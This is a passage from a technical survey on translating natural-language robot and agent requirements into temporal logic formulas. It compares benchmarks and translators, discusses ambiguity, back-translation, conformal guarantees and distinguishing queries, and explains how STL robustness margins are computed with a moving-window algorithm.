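The model writes the formula as a tree, with an operator at each branching point, so the grouping is unambiguous. Training rewarded correct intermediate steps as well as a correct final formula. A correct step earned only half credit if the final formula was wrong, and steps after a faulty one earned nothing. These rules limited the reward for plausible reasoning that led to a wrong formula.

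On DeepSTL, an older benchmark without unit conversions, a version of the model without tools matched 81.4% of the reference formulas. Claude Opus 4.7 matched 66.0% and GPT-5.4 matched 51.5%. Ye and colleagues built a harder benchmark, STL-Bench, with 28,880 requirements in English and Chinese, about three quarters of which need some computation. The full model with tools matched 51% of the English references and 47% of the Chinese ones. Without tools, it matched 42% and 33% respectively. The best commercial model matched 31% of the English references.

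Much of that lead disappears when people judge the formulas. Automatic matching rejects a formula that uses "rotational_speed" where the reference has "rpm", although both mean the same signal. Human judges accepted 53% of the formulas from both ReasonSTL and Claude Opus 4.7 on 100 English cases. On about 200 human-written requirements, ReasonSTL scored 54% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 53%. ReasonSTL is small enough to run on a company's own hardware, which keeps confidential requirements in-house, but it isn't clearly more accurate.

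Ye and colleagues sorted 75 of GPT-5.4's errors, some of which belonged to more than one type:

- In 30 cases, the model added an operator for a change where the reference had a level. For "if the current surges past 75 amperes", it wrote the equivalent of ↑(current > 75) instead of current > 75.
- In 26 cases, it got a number or a unit wrong.
- In 26 cases, it chose a different signal name from the reference.

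The first type is partly a matter of convention. The benchmark treats verbs such as "surge" and "drop" as describing levels unless the requirement explicitly describes a transition, but a reader could reasonably take "surges past" as an event. The corridor robot needs both readings, one for its chime and one for its speed limit.

ReasonSTL made a more dangerous kind of error in a requirement for an antenna. During a 120-second manoeuvre, the pitch angle had to stay under 1.2 degrees, and if it exceeded 0.8 degrees it had to fall below 0.5 degrees within 15 seconds. The model put the second rule outside the "always" operator. The resulting formula checks the second rule only at the first moment of the manoeuvre. The same slip in Formula B would give

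d ≤ 1.0 → F[0,2](v ≤ 0.2)

without the G. In the example run, the nearest person is 1.6 m away at the start, so the condition is false at that moment and the whole run satisfies the formula. The robot could then pass anyone at full speed for the rest of the day.

Reference formulas can also be wrong. One STL-Bench requirement is that a robot arm must stay within 5 cm of a target, but its reference formula allows only 5 mm in each direction. Ye and colleagues conclude that ReasonSTL is a drafting assistant and is too inaccurate for unsupervised use in safety-critical systems. Their comparison used commercial models older than Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so current models may do better on STL.

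### Answering questions instead of writing

Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, ask whether a translator needs to generate text at all. Their example is "Visit street 5 while ensuring you never enter parking lot 2". Four questions are enough to identify the formula. Does the instruction name a place to visit? Which one? Does it name a place to avoid? Which one? A conventional program, the renderer, then inserts the answers into fixed templates and joins them:

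F street_5 ∧ G ¬parking_lot_2

A classifier answers the questions by reading the instruction and returning a probability for each permitted answer. Schön and colleagues built theirs from LAYA, an open model with 421 million parameters, which is small enough to run on a robot's own computer. The original LAYA needs a separate run for each question. Their one-pass translator gives each question its own small output network, so the model reads the instruction once and answers all the questions together.

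A fixed list of questions covers only the patterns that its designers foresaw. For nested instructions, Schön and colleagues use a second translator that builds the formula from the outside in, asking at each open position which symbol belongs there. One of their examples tells the robot that, each time it is at street 5, it must keep away from parking lot 2 until it gets to house 4. The target formula is

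G(street_5 → (¬parking_lot_2 U house_4))

The first run of the model selects G, and the second selects the arrow. The third fills the two sides of the arrow with street_5 and U, the fourth adds ¬ and house_4, and the fifth adds parking_lot_2. A mistake in an early run affects every part of the formula below it.

Both translators always produce a well-formed formula, and the designers know the maximum number of runs in advance. Accuracy has a ceiling, however. If E is the event that the translator can express the intended formula at all, then

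P(correct) = P(E) × P(correct, given E).

Schön and colleagues tested their translators on three benchmarks:

- *Open APs* has 678 instructions for a robot that visits places, carries objects and takes photos. The program extracts the names of places and objects from each instruction.
- *Unseen Patterns* has 1,992 sentences about five colours. None of the test formulas has the same operator structure as a formula in the training data. This benchmark needs the level-by-level translator, and the other two use the one-pass version.
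- *Mine Rover* has 599 commands for a wheeled robot that inspects a mine. A language model paraphrased them to resemble what a human operator would type.

A translation counted as correct if it was logically equivalent to the reference, meaning that exactly the same runs satisfy both formulas. The program Spot checks this for LTL. G ¬p and ¬F p count as the same answer under this test, but a text comparison would treat them as different.

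The table compares the results with those of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the most accurate local language model the team fine-tuned, and of two commercial models that run in data centres. The times are for one instruction on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer.

| | Open APs | Unseen Patterns | Mine Rover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schön and colleagues' translator | 80.0% | 66.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned | 80.1% | 52.2% | 83.6% |
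| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0% | 74.0% | 97.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.5% | 73.3% | 96.2% |
| Time on the Pi, their translator | 0.87 s | 7.47 s | 1.31 s |
| Time on the Pi, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.24 s | 1.90 s | 6.37 s |

The commercial models are the most accurate throughout, without any training on the task, but they need a network connection, which a rover underground may not have. Among the models that run locally, the question-answering design is at least as accurate as the alternatives. Its one-pass version is also faster and uses about a third to a fifth of the energy. Its level-by-level version is slower than Qwen and uses about four times the energy. The level-by-level version gains accuracy on unfamiliar formulas but takes several seconds, which would be acceptable for a new delivery job but not for a command to stop.

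The ceiling explains little of the error on Open APs, because the question list can express 674 of the 678 reference formulas (99.4%). The translator was correct on about 80.5% of the instructions that the list can express, and nearly all of its errors came from answering the questions incorrectly.

The question-answering translator also produced identical formulas on the Pi and on a laptop. The fine-tuned language models gave the same formula on both machines for only 84–99% of instructions, because tiny rounding differences can change one token and then the rest of the formula. Laptop tests of such a model therefore don't fully cover how it will behave on the robot.

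### A 4.6% error rate

At 95.4% accuracy, about 28 of the rover's 599 commands were mistranslated. If errors are independent and an operator gives 20 commands in a shift, the chance of at least one mistranslation is 1 − 0.954²⁰, or about 61%. With Claude Opus 5.5, that chance would be about 43%.

The harm from a mistranslation depends on which part of the formula is wrong, but the accuracy figure counts all errors alike. If the rover photographs the wrong tunnel, someone loses a few minutes. But one of its commands is to fetch an explosive charge, blast a vein of ore and leave the blast zone within 60 seconds, and a wrong place or deadline in that formula could be fatal. The wrong formulas are all well formed, so the rover would accept them. A monitor generated from the same formula would also raise no alarm, because the rover would be doing what the formula requires.

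The figure may be too high for real users. The translator scored 98.9% and 99.3% on two other sets of rover commands, which tested new formulas and new combinations of patterns, so rewording was harder for it than new content. People in a hurry may reword more freely than a language model does. The designers also built the question list and the test commands from the same eleven families of patterns, so the translator could express every test command. If a real operator asks for something outside the list, the translator will still return a formula.

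These are also LTL tasks, and their formulas contain no numerical thresholds. The rover's "low_battery" is a ready-made proposition that is true below 30% charge. The 60-second deadline is also a ready-made proposition, and the operator can choose only 30, 60 or 120 seconds. For the corridor robot, an engineer would similarly define the propositions "close" and "slow" with fixed values of 1.0 m and 0.2 m/s. The translator could then produce G(close → F slow), but not the two-second limit of Formula B, and a supervisor could not ask for a distance of 1.5 m. Schön and colleagues leave STL to future work. ReasonSTL's results suggest that thresholds and time limits make the task considerably harder, although the two studies used different models, data and scoring.

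A fixed menu has a safety advantage because an engineer can review each threshold once, before the robot goes into use. A translation error then cannot change 0.2 m/s to 20 m/s.

### Typed obligations from a prompt

A language model and a renderer can also split the work so that the model has more freedom. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) does this for software agents, which plan a series of actions such as sending a message or making a payment. The model takes the user's request and a list of the available actions, and proposes obligations, each of which must have one of ten types. For example, "precedence" means one action may happen only after another, "response" means one action must eventually be followed by another, and "side-effect allowlist" means only the listed actions may change anything. Trusted code rejects any obligation that is malformed or names an unknown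 action, and compiles the rest into formulas.

The formulas are in computation tree logic (CTL), which adds "on every path" (A) and "on some path" (E) to operators such as G and F. This suits a plan with if-branches, which can unfold in several ways. One request was to check the transaction history and then, if something looked suspicious, to change the password. The model proposed an obligation of the type "enables", and the code compiled it into

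AG(check_history → EF change_password)

The formula requires that it remain possible to change the password after the check. It is valid but weak, because a plan that changes the password every time, regardless of what the history shows, also satisfies it.

Nikolaou and colleagues tested the extractor on 97 tasks with known solutions. Counting only actions that change something, it identified exactly the required set on 85 tasks (87.6%), or 88 (90.7%) with credit for actions that the request made conditional. These figures don't measure whether whole formulas are equivalent, so they aren't comparable with the accuracies on the rover. In a smaller test of 20 cases, every extracted formula matched one written by hand.

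The experiment also shows that typed forms improve validity only slightly on average when the model is capable. Claude Haiku 4.5 used a nonexistent name only once in 494 formulas when it wrote CTL directly, and never when it used the typed forms. GPT-4.1 nano, a small and cheap model, used nonexistent names in 419 of the 655 formulas it wrote directly in CTL. With typed forms, however, trusted code can guarantee that no invalid formula gets through, whichever model is used.

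### What the instruction leaves out

Every method so far is designed to reproduce what the user said. But a user who gives a robot a task usually says what to achieve and takes for granted that it won't hurt anyone on the way. For example, "Take this parcel to room 12" becomes something like F deliver(parcel, room_12). A run satisfies this formula even if the robot brushes past three people at full speed before delivering the parcel.

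The mine rover has the same gap. One of its patterns, G(person → hold), requires it to hold still whenever a person is nearby, but the translator adds this rule only if the command states it. The formula for a blasting command specifies the explosive, the place and the deadline, but does not mention people. Better translation would not close the gap, because adding a rule that the operator did not mention would count as an error.

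Nikolaou and colleagues separate the two kinds of requirement. In the password example, the formula from the user's request describes the task, and a fixed policy written before the request arrived adds that the new password must come from a trusted source. Both are needed because a plan that does nothing satisfies the policy, and a plan that sets a password chosen by a stranger can satisfy the request.

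The corridor robot can use the same arrangement. Its engineers write Formulas A, B and C once, from an analysis of what could go wrong, and review them carefully. The translator produces only the task formula, and the robot must satisfy it and all three safety formulas. A mistranslated task may send the robot to the wrong room, but the monitor still checks its distance and speed on the way.

A formula translated from a user's command can conflict with a safety formula. "Follow 30 centimetres behind me" translates into G(d ≤ 0.3), and no run can satisfy both that and the safety formula G(d ≥ 0.5). A program that works on LTL, such as Spot, would not detect the contradiction, because it treats "d ≤ 0.3" and "d ≥ 0.5" as unrelated propositions unless someone adds the fact that they can't both be true. The designers also have to decide beforehand which formula takes priority. For a minimum distance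 from people, that should be the safety formula. The robot should then refuse the command and tell the user why.

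## Checking that the formula says what the user meant

A supervisor tells the corridor robot to "slow down within two seconds when a person is near and stay slow until they leave". If "near" means d ≤ 1.0 and "slow" means v ≤ 0.2, as before, the sentence still has at least three readings:

- **Reading 1:** G(near → F[0,2](slow U ¬near)). Within two seconds the robot is slow, and it stays slow until the person is more than 1.0 m away.
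- **Reading 2:** G(near → F[0,2]((slow U ¬near) ∨ G slow)). The same, but if the person never leaves, the robot may simply stay slow to the end of the run.
- **Reading 3:** G(near → F[0,2]((slow U d > 1.5) ∨ G slow)). Like Reading 2, but a person has left only when they are more than 1.5 m away.

Reading 1 looks the most literal. However, U requires its right-hand side to come true at some point, so the robot breaks this rule if the person stays. Here is a run in which someone walks up to the robot and stops:

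| t (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d (m) | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| v (m/s) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |

The three readings disagree on this run and on the earlier example run, in which the person has moved off to 1.2 m by t = 6 and the robot speeds up to 0.4 m/s:

| | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person walks past (earlier run) | satisfied | satisfied | violated |
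| Person stops beside the robot | violated | satisfied | satisfied |

All three formulas are well formed, and a monitor would enforce any of them faithfully.

Ambiguous sentences are common in requirements. In *LTLGuard*, Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026) give the example "every request is followed by a grant", which could mean a grant in the same step, in the next step or at any later time. They present a tool that translates requirements into LTL with small language models. On 36 difficult sentences, the tool matched the expert's formula for 50.0%. The figure rose to 63.9% when they also accepted other plausible readings, which accounted for 5 of the 18 apparent errors.

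### Reading the formula

The simplest check is to show someone the formula, but people often misread temporal logic. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) studied how people translate between LTL and English in both directions and match formulas to traces, and found several misconceptions. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023) tested whether people, including some with no training in formal methods, can use formulas to judge if a system is safe. It concluded that temporal formulas are not inherently readable and that experts overestimate how readable they are. Since experts usually do the reviewing, a reviewer's confidence is weak evidence that a formula is right.

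People may find a formula easier to check in pieces. An older tool called nl2spec shows the user how it translated each phrase and lets them correct it. According to figures that Andresel and colleagues reproduce for the same 36 sentences, nl2spec with OpenAI's Codex model got at most 58.3% right without corrections and 86.1% with them. With GPT-3.5 the gain was smaller, from 47.2% to 58.3%.

Another option is to translate the formula back into English and compare the result with the original sentence. Wang and colleagues automate this with two language models, one that writes the English and one that scores how well it matches. In one of their examples, whenever p₁ held, p₂ had to hold from 3 to 12 time units later. The translator had written G[3,12](p₁ → p₂) instead of G(p₁ → G[3,12] p₂), which applies the rule only from 3 to 12 time units after the start. The back-translation made the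 misplaced window visible, and the second model gave it 40 out of 100 for time constraints.

The signal is much weaker over many translations. When Wang and colleagues compared wrong STL formulas from GPT-5.2 with correct ones, the wrong formula scored worse in only about 63% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Translating a formula back into English can also preserve the ambiguity. Readings 1 and 2 both translate naturally into "stay slow until the person leaves", because the English word "until" leaves open whether the person must leave at all, so the supervisor would approve either formula. A useful back-translation of Reading 1 would have to add "and the person must eventually leave", which is odd enough for the supervisor to notice.

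### Comparing several translations

If a translator gives different formulas for the same sentence, the translation is probably wrong. Wang and colleagues translate each instruction five times and group the equivalent formulas. On the STL test, 77.8% of the translations were wrong when the five disagreed, and 37.5% were still wrong when all five agreed. Combining this check with back-translation raised the 63% figure to 71%.

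Agreement shows only that the translator consistently picks one reading, which may not be the user's. That preference can come from examples in the prompt, as Andresel and colleagues show. Their tool adds similar sentences with known formulas to the prompt. For "Whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually", it translated the condition as "not both" when the prompt included a nearly identical example with that reading, and as "neither" when it didn't. Changing the formula stored with the example changed the output again, so the reading depended on examples chosen before the user entered the sentence.

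The equivalence test can also miss formulas that are equivalent. Wang and colleagues' test detects reordered terms and standard rewritings of "and", "or" and "not". It would not detect that Reading 2 and Formula C, G(H[0,2](d ≤ 1.0) → v ≤ 0.2), impose the same requirement except when a recording starts or stops during an encounter. Ye and colleagues note a similar limit in their comparison of formula trees. These misses are fairly harmless, since at worst the user answers an unnecessary question.

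Repeated translation finds alternative readings only by chance. Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic*, derive them from the grammar of the sentence. Their example is "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A". A parser keeps up to 40 ways of grouping the words, fixed templates turn each grouping into a formula, and the program merges duplicates. Two formulas remain:

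- F[0,10] B ∨ (F[0,10] C ∧ G[0,10] ¬A), where the robot must avoid A only if it chooses C.
- F[0,10](B ∨ C) ∧ G[0,10] ¬A, where it must avoid A in either case.

The program scores the two readings 68% and 32%. These scores reflect the parser's preferences, so they are a poor guide to what the user wants. In another example, the robot must reach B within 10 seconds and then C within 15 seconds "while avoiding A". The reading in which it avoids A only on the way from B to C scores 99%, and the reading in which it avoids A throughout scores 1%. A system that kept only the top reading would let the robot drive through A on its way to B.

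The method found exactly the readings that Fushimi and colleagues had identified by hand for 12 test sentences. ChatGPT found 11 of the 14 readings of the five ambiguous sentences. The test is small, though, and the templates cover little beyond reaching, avoiding, sequences and choices, with explicit time limits. The method would also miss the supervisor's ambiguity, because the three readings group the words in the same way but differ in what "until" and "leave" mean.

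### Asking about runs

Users who can't read formulas can often say whether a robot's behaviour is acceptable. A *distinguishing trace* is a run that satisfies one candidate formula and violates another, so the user's verdict on it rules one of them out. The supervisor needs to answer only two questions:

1. Someone stops 0.8 m from the robot, and it stands still beside them. Is that acceptable? "Yes" rules out Reading 1.
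2. Someone walks past, and the robot speeds up when they are 1.2 m away. Is that acceptable? "Yes" rules out Reading 3.

*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) uses such questions to find a formula without any translator. The program starts with ten labelled runs and lists every LTL formula, up to a chosen size, that fits the labels. It takes one of the smallest as its hypothesis, picks another formula from the list and searches for a run on which the two give different results. Either answer from the user eliminates at least one of them. If no such run exists, the two are equivalent and the program discards the second without asking. It stops when no formula left on the list differs from the hypothesis.

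The program found the right formula in all 180 tests, sometimes starting from millions of candidates. After the first ten labels, it needed 6.2 questions on average, or 2.5 when it showed only runs possible in a particular simulated environment. Larger formulas need more questions. Reading 1 without its two-second limit has size 7 by Roy and Huang's count, the largest size they tested. Formulas of that size took 20.9 labelled runs on average and 32 at most, including the first ten.

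Choosing the runs carefully matters. A version of the program that gave up sooner compared its hypothesis with only three rivals at a time and often stopped at a wrong formula. When Roy and Huang tested those wrong formulas in the simulated environments, 60 random runs exposed only 3 of 135, because the situations in which they differed from the right formula were rare. A user who watches recordings of ordinary days could miss the same errors.

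All the answers in these experiments came from a program that knew the target formula. A real supervisor may misjudge a run, and a single wrong label permanently removes the correct formula from the list. Roy and Huang did test wrong hints, in which the simulated user misdescribed part of the requirement. Wrong hints did no lasting harm when the program used hints only to decide which rival formulas to try first. When it used hints to narrow the search, wrong ones cut the success rate from 100% to between 54% and 74%, while correct ones reduced the number of questions by at most 16%. The method's formulas also have no numerical thresholds or time limits, so it could settle the first of the supervisor's questions but could not find the 1.5 m in Reading 3.

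### Checking requirements against each other

A mistranslated formula sometimes contradicts another requirement, and software can detect this without the user's help. LTLGuard passes all the formulas to a satisfiability checker, a program that searches for a run on which every formula is true. If no such run exists, the checker returns a small set of formulas that conflict with each other.

Andresel and colleagues tried three requirements: every request must be granted, requests will not be granted, and some request will be made. The tool produced

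G(request → F granted) ∧ G ¬granted ∧ F request

and the checker correctly reported a conflict. The third requirement is essential, because a run without any requests satisfies the first two. When they reworded the second requirement as "no request shall be granted", the tool mistranslated it as G ¬request. The checker again reported a conflict, but now between G ¬request and F request, which pointed to the translation error.

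With two other wordings, one version of the tool joined the formulas with "or" instead of "and". The combined formula was satisfiable, so the conflict went unnoticed. The test used only these three requirements and five rewordings of the second.

A consistency check can't detect a wrong formula that doesn't conflict with the others. All three readings of the supervisor's sentence are compatible with Formulas A, B and C, since a run in an empty corridor satisfies them all. The readings still pass a stricter check that adds F near, which requires someone to come close. LTLGuard can also send a conflict back to the language model for repair. That is risky when the user's own requirements conflict, because the model can then restore consistency only by changing what the user asked for.

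### Translators that ask or abstain

A translator can also pass doubtful cases to a person. Conformal prediction is one way to set the threshold for doing so. It uses errors on held-out examples to bound errors on new ones.

*ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds an LTL formula one operator or proposition at a time. At each step it queries GPT-4o ten times for the next one and keeps the answers whose frequency is above a cut-off calculated from 200 instructions with known formulas. If one answer remains, it uses that answer. If several remain, it queries a second model, DeepSeek-V3, and keeps only the answers that pass the cut-off for both models. If there are still several, the user chooses one, or stops the translation if the right answer isn't among them, which counts as a failure.

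For an instruction ξ, a resulting formula φ and an error rate α chosen in advance, the guarantee is

P(φ ≡ ξ) ≥ 1 − α,

where ≡ means that exactly the same robot plans satisfy both. The guarantee has three conditions. New instructions must come from the same distribution as the 200 calibration instructions, the program's settings must stay the same, and the user must pick the right answer whenever it is on the list. The probability is also an average over instructions, so one kind of instruction may fail much more often than another.

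| Target | Success with second model | Instructions needing a person | Success without second model | Instructions needing a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.4% | 0% | 95.3% | 30% |
| 97% | 96.8% | 2.5% | 97.0% | 36% |
| 99% | 99.2% | 4% | 98.2% | 36.5% |

The measured rates are close to the targets, and the second model saves the user most of the work. However, the instructions are all for one kind of delivery robot with four skills, and Sundarsingh and colleagues decided which formula was correct. One instruction tells the robot to avoid a region until it reaches a certain street "while delivering" a pass. They treat the delivery as a separate task that can happen at any time, although the sentence could also mean that the robot should deliver the pass after reaching the street. They acknowledge that the guarantee does not cover users who read such sentences differently from the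 person who prepared the calibration data, so a translator that is 99% reliable by that person's reading can still give these users formulas they did not mean.

Wang and colleagues add a filter to an existing translator. The filter combines the back-translation and repeated-translation scores, and either accepts the formula or withholds it. Its guarantee is

P(accepted and wrong) ≤ α,

provided that new instructions resemble the calibration instructions. With α = 10%, the measured rates for three difficulty levels of STL instructions were 6.9%, 9.7% and 9.4%.

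The probability in this guarantee covers all instructions, including those the filter withholds, so the error rate among accepted formulas can be higher. With one threshold for all difficulty levels, the filter accepted 34.7% of GPT-5.2's STL translations. If 10% of all instructions are accepted and wrong, then 0.10/0.347, or about 29%, of the accepted formulas are wrong. That is better than the 48% error rate without the filter, but far too high for a safety rule. The other 65% of instructions would go to a person. The filter works much better with a more accurate translator. It accepted 88.9% of formulas from a fine-tuned model that was wrong about 15% of the time, although those formulas were in a different logic for spatial tasks. When the calibration data can't support the chosen α, the filter withholds everything, as it did for GPT-5.2's LTL translations at α = 10%.

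An extra test rejects instructions that look different from the calibration data. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues calibrated the filter on moderately complex instructions and applied it to the most complex ones. The rate of accepted errors was 12.3%, above the 10% limit, and the extra test reduced it to 7.6%.

### Learning the requirement from examples

Examples of good and bad behaviour can replace the sentence. Chen, Giustini and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Level Communication Requirements to KPIs via Conformal Signal Temporal Logic Learning*, do this for mobile networks, where users can say whether a game ran well but not which delays are tolerable. Their method learns STL formulas from labelled network data and returns a set that, with high probability, contains at least one formula with the desired accuracy.

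Several formulas usually fit the same examples. Raha, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Synthesizing Efficiently Monitorable Formulas in Metric Temporal Logic*, describe a few six-second runs of a self-driving car, some of which ended in a collision. Two rules separate the good runs from the bad ones at every moment:

- F[0,3] brake: the car brakes at least once in every three seconds, whether or not anything is in the way.
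- obstacle → F[0,1] brake: the car brakes within one second when there is an obstacle.

Most learning programs search for the shortest formula, which here is the first. Raha and colleagues' program can also limit how far a formula looks into the future. With a limit of one second, it would reject the first rule because the second gives a faster verdict, not because the second makes more sense as a safety rule. An English description of what happens in the traces can help exclude such accidental patterns. *Integrating Explanations in Learning LTL Specifications from Demonstrations* (2024) gives a language model both the traces and such a description.

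Examples of safe behavior alone can't determine a safety limit. Suppose an engineer wants to learn c in G(d ≥ c) from safe runs of the corridor robot. In the two runs in this section, the smallest distances d are 0.7 m and 0.8 m. Every c up to 0.7 fits, including zero, which would let the robot touch people. The strictest value that fits, 0.7, would trigger an alarm the next time the robot passed someone safely at 0.6 m. More safe runs can lower the upper bound on c, but they can't set a lower bound.

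Unsafe runs provide a lower bound on c. If someone labels a run with a smallest distance of 0.4 m as unsafe because of that distance, then 0.4 < c ≤ 0.7. The reason matters because, if the robot was also moving fast, the label might be about its speed. Each further question about a run in the middle of the interval halves it, so five questions would narrow it to about 1 cm. The runs near the limit should come from simulation, because collecting them with a real robot would endanger people. Few people could tell from watching a simulation whether 0.50 m is safe and 0.49 m is not, so a limit that precise has to come from an analysis of braking distances, sensor errors and possible injuries.

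## Computing the margin of a run

A monitor can also compute a run's *robustness*, or margin, which measures how far the run is from violating a formula. The margin is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. Yamaguchi and colleagues illustrate this with two controllers whose output must never exceed 1.1. The first output peaks at 1.052, so its margin is +0.048. The second peaks at 1.298, so its margin is −0.198, and the engineer must lower the peak by at least 0.198 to meet the requirement.

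### One rule for each operator

The monitor first computes a margin for each predicate and then combines these numbers by following the structure of the formula:

| Formula | Margin at time t |
|---|---|
| f > c or f ≥ c | f(t) − c |
| f < c or f ≤ c | c − f(t) |
| ¬φ | minus the margin of φ |
| φ ∨ ψ | the larger of the two margins |
| φ ∧ ψ | the smaller of the two margins |
| φ → ψ | the larger of minus the margin of φ and the margin of ψ |
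| F[a,b] φ | the largest margin of φ between t + a and t + b |
| G[a,b] φ | the smallest margin of φ between t + a and t + b |
| φ U[a,b] ψ | for each t′ between t + a and t + b, take the smaller of ψ's margin at t′ and φ's smallest margin from t up to but not including t′; the largest of these results is the margin |

The past operators O, H and S follow the same rules over past windows. Other definitions exist, but this one is the most common in testing and monitoring, according to *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026).

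For Formula A, G(d ≥ 0.5), the monitor subtracts 0.5 from each of the seven distances in the example run. The results are 1.1, 0.8, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7. The smallest is 0.2, so the run satisfies Formula A with a margin of 0.2 m.

The margin of formula B, G(d ≤ 1.0 → F[0,2](v ≤ 0.2)), takes more steps to compute. The margin of "d ≤ 1.0" is 1.0 − d, and the implication reverses its sign, giving d − 1.0.

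| t (s) | d − 1.0 | 0.2 − v | F[0,2](v ≤ 0.2) | Implication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.3 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.4 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | −0.1 | −0.3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | −0.3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Each entry in the fourth column is the largest value of 0.2 − v in that row and the next two. Each entry in the last column is the larger of the entries in the second and fourth columns. The smallest entry in the last column is 0.05, which is the margin of Formula B from 0 to 4 seconds. The windows that open at 5 and 6 seconds extend past the end of the recording, and the next section deals with this problem.

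The rule for "until" works in the same way. At t = 4 the person is 0.7 m away, and the formula (v ≤ 0.2) U (d > 1.0) requires the robot to stay slow until the person is more than 1.0 m away. This first happens at t = 6, with a margin of 0.2. At t = 4 and t = 5, the speed has a margin of 0.05. Choosing t′ = 6 therefore gives 0.05, the smaller of the two margins. No earlier t′ gives a larger result, so the formula's margin is 0.05.

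Because the rules only select values and change signs, every margin comes from one predicate at one moment. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) calls this moment the critical time point and explains how to trace it through nested operators. In Formula B, the G reaches its minimum at t = 2, where the value of the F comes from t = 4. An engineer investigating the small margin would therefore check the speed at 4 seconds. If it had been 0.18 m/s instead of 0.15, the margin would have been 0.02.

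### Two guarantees

Fainekos and Pappas proved two properties that make the margin useful. Donzé and Maler restated them for STL in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (2010). Let ρ be the margin of a formula on some trace.

- **Sign:** If ρ > 0, the trace satisfies the formula. If ρ < 0, the trace violates it.
- **Tolerance:** If a disturbance changes the margin of every predicate by less than |ρ| at every moment, the verdict stays the same.

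The sign guarantee holds because taking the larger of two margins corresponds to "or", and taking the smaller corresponds to "and". The larger is positive when at least one margin is positive, and the smaller is positive only when both are. A margin of zero does not determine whether a requirement is satisfied, because f − c is zero at the threshold for both f > c and f ≥ c. For example, a robot exactly 0.5 m from a person satisfies d ≥ 0.5 but violates d > 0.5. Some definitions count zero as satisfied, including the one in *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues, 2015).

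The tolerance guarantee holds because if every number in a list changes by less than |ρ|, the minimum and maximum also change by less than |ρ|. Reversing signs doesn't affect the size of a change, so the final margin also changes by less than |ρ| and cannot cross zero. For Formula A, the verdict is correct as long as the robot's sensors measure every distance in the run to within 0.19 m, even if all the errors are in the worst direction.

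The guarantee applies to changes in the predicates' values, which can be larger than the errors in the raw measurements. With the published parameter values of the motorway safe-distance rule, an error of 0.5 m/s in the speed of a car driving at 30 m/s changes the required gap by about 1.7 m, which a margin of 1 m would not cover.

The computed margin can also be smaller than the true margin, which Fainekos and Pappas define as the distance from the trace to the nearest trace with the opposite verdict. In their example, a signal stays at 0, and the formula requires it always to be between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. Each range alone gives a margin of 1, so the rule for "or" also gives 1. But together the ranges cover everything from −2 to 2, so the signal could move by almost 2 in either direction without violating the formula. Even a formula that no trace can violate, such as "x ≥ 0 or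 x ≤ 0", gets a margin of 0 when x is 0.

These errors are conservative because the computed margin never overstates the tolerance. For a satisfied formula built from predicates with only "and" and "always", the computed margin equals the tolerance, so the 0.2 m for Formula A is exact.

A large enough margin can also show that a requirement holds between samples. Fainekos and Pappas show that a verdict on the samples extends to the continuous signal if the signal cannot change by more than the margin in the time between samples. Suppose the margin is 0.2 m and the distance between the robot and a person can change at no more than 2 m/s. At one sample per second, the distance could change by 2 m between samples, so the margin would give no assurance. At 20 samples per second, it could change by only 0.1 m, so the robot would also have kept its distance between samples. For formulas with time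 windows, each window must also contain enough samples.

### Minima and maxima over a moving window

Evaluating the temporal operators takes most of the computation in finding a margin. At 100 samples per second, a 10-second window contains 1,001 samples. A simple program would make 1,000 comparisons to find the largest value, then repeat nearly all of them when the next sample arrived.

Lemire, in *Streaming Maximum-Minimum Filter Using No More than Three Comparisons per Element*, avoids the repetition with a double-ended queue, a list from which a program can remove items at both ends. The queue keeps only the samples that could still become the maximum. An older sample can never be the maximum again once a larger one has arrived, because the larger one will also stay in the window for longer. For each new sample, the program takes four steps:

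1. Remove the sample at the front if it has left the window.
2. Remove samples from the back as long as they are no larger than the new one.
3. Add the new sample at the back.
4. Read the maximum from the front.

Formula C, G(H[0,2](d ≤ 1.0) → v ≤ 0.2), needs such a maximum. The margin of H[0,2](d ≤ 1.0) is the smallest value of 1.0 − d in the last two seconds, which is 1.0 minus the largest distance in that time. With one sample per second, the window holds three samples:

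| t (s) | New d | Removed from the front | Removed from the back | Queue afterwards | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | | | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 1.3 | | | 1.6, 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 0.9 | | | 1.6, 1.3, 0.9 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.6 | | 1.3, 0.9, 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 1.3 | | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7, 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 1.2 | | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

While the person approaches, the queue grows because each older, larger distance may still be the maximum. When the person starts to leave, the new distance of 0.9 means that 0.7 and 0.8 can no longer be the maximum. At t = 4 the largest distance is 0.9, so the margin of the H is 0.1. For a minimum, the program removes samples from the back that are no smaller than the new one.

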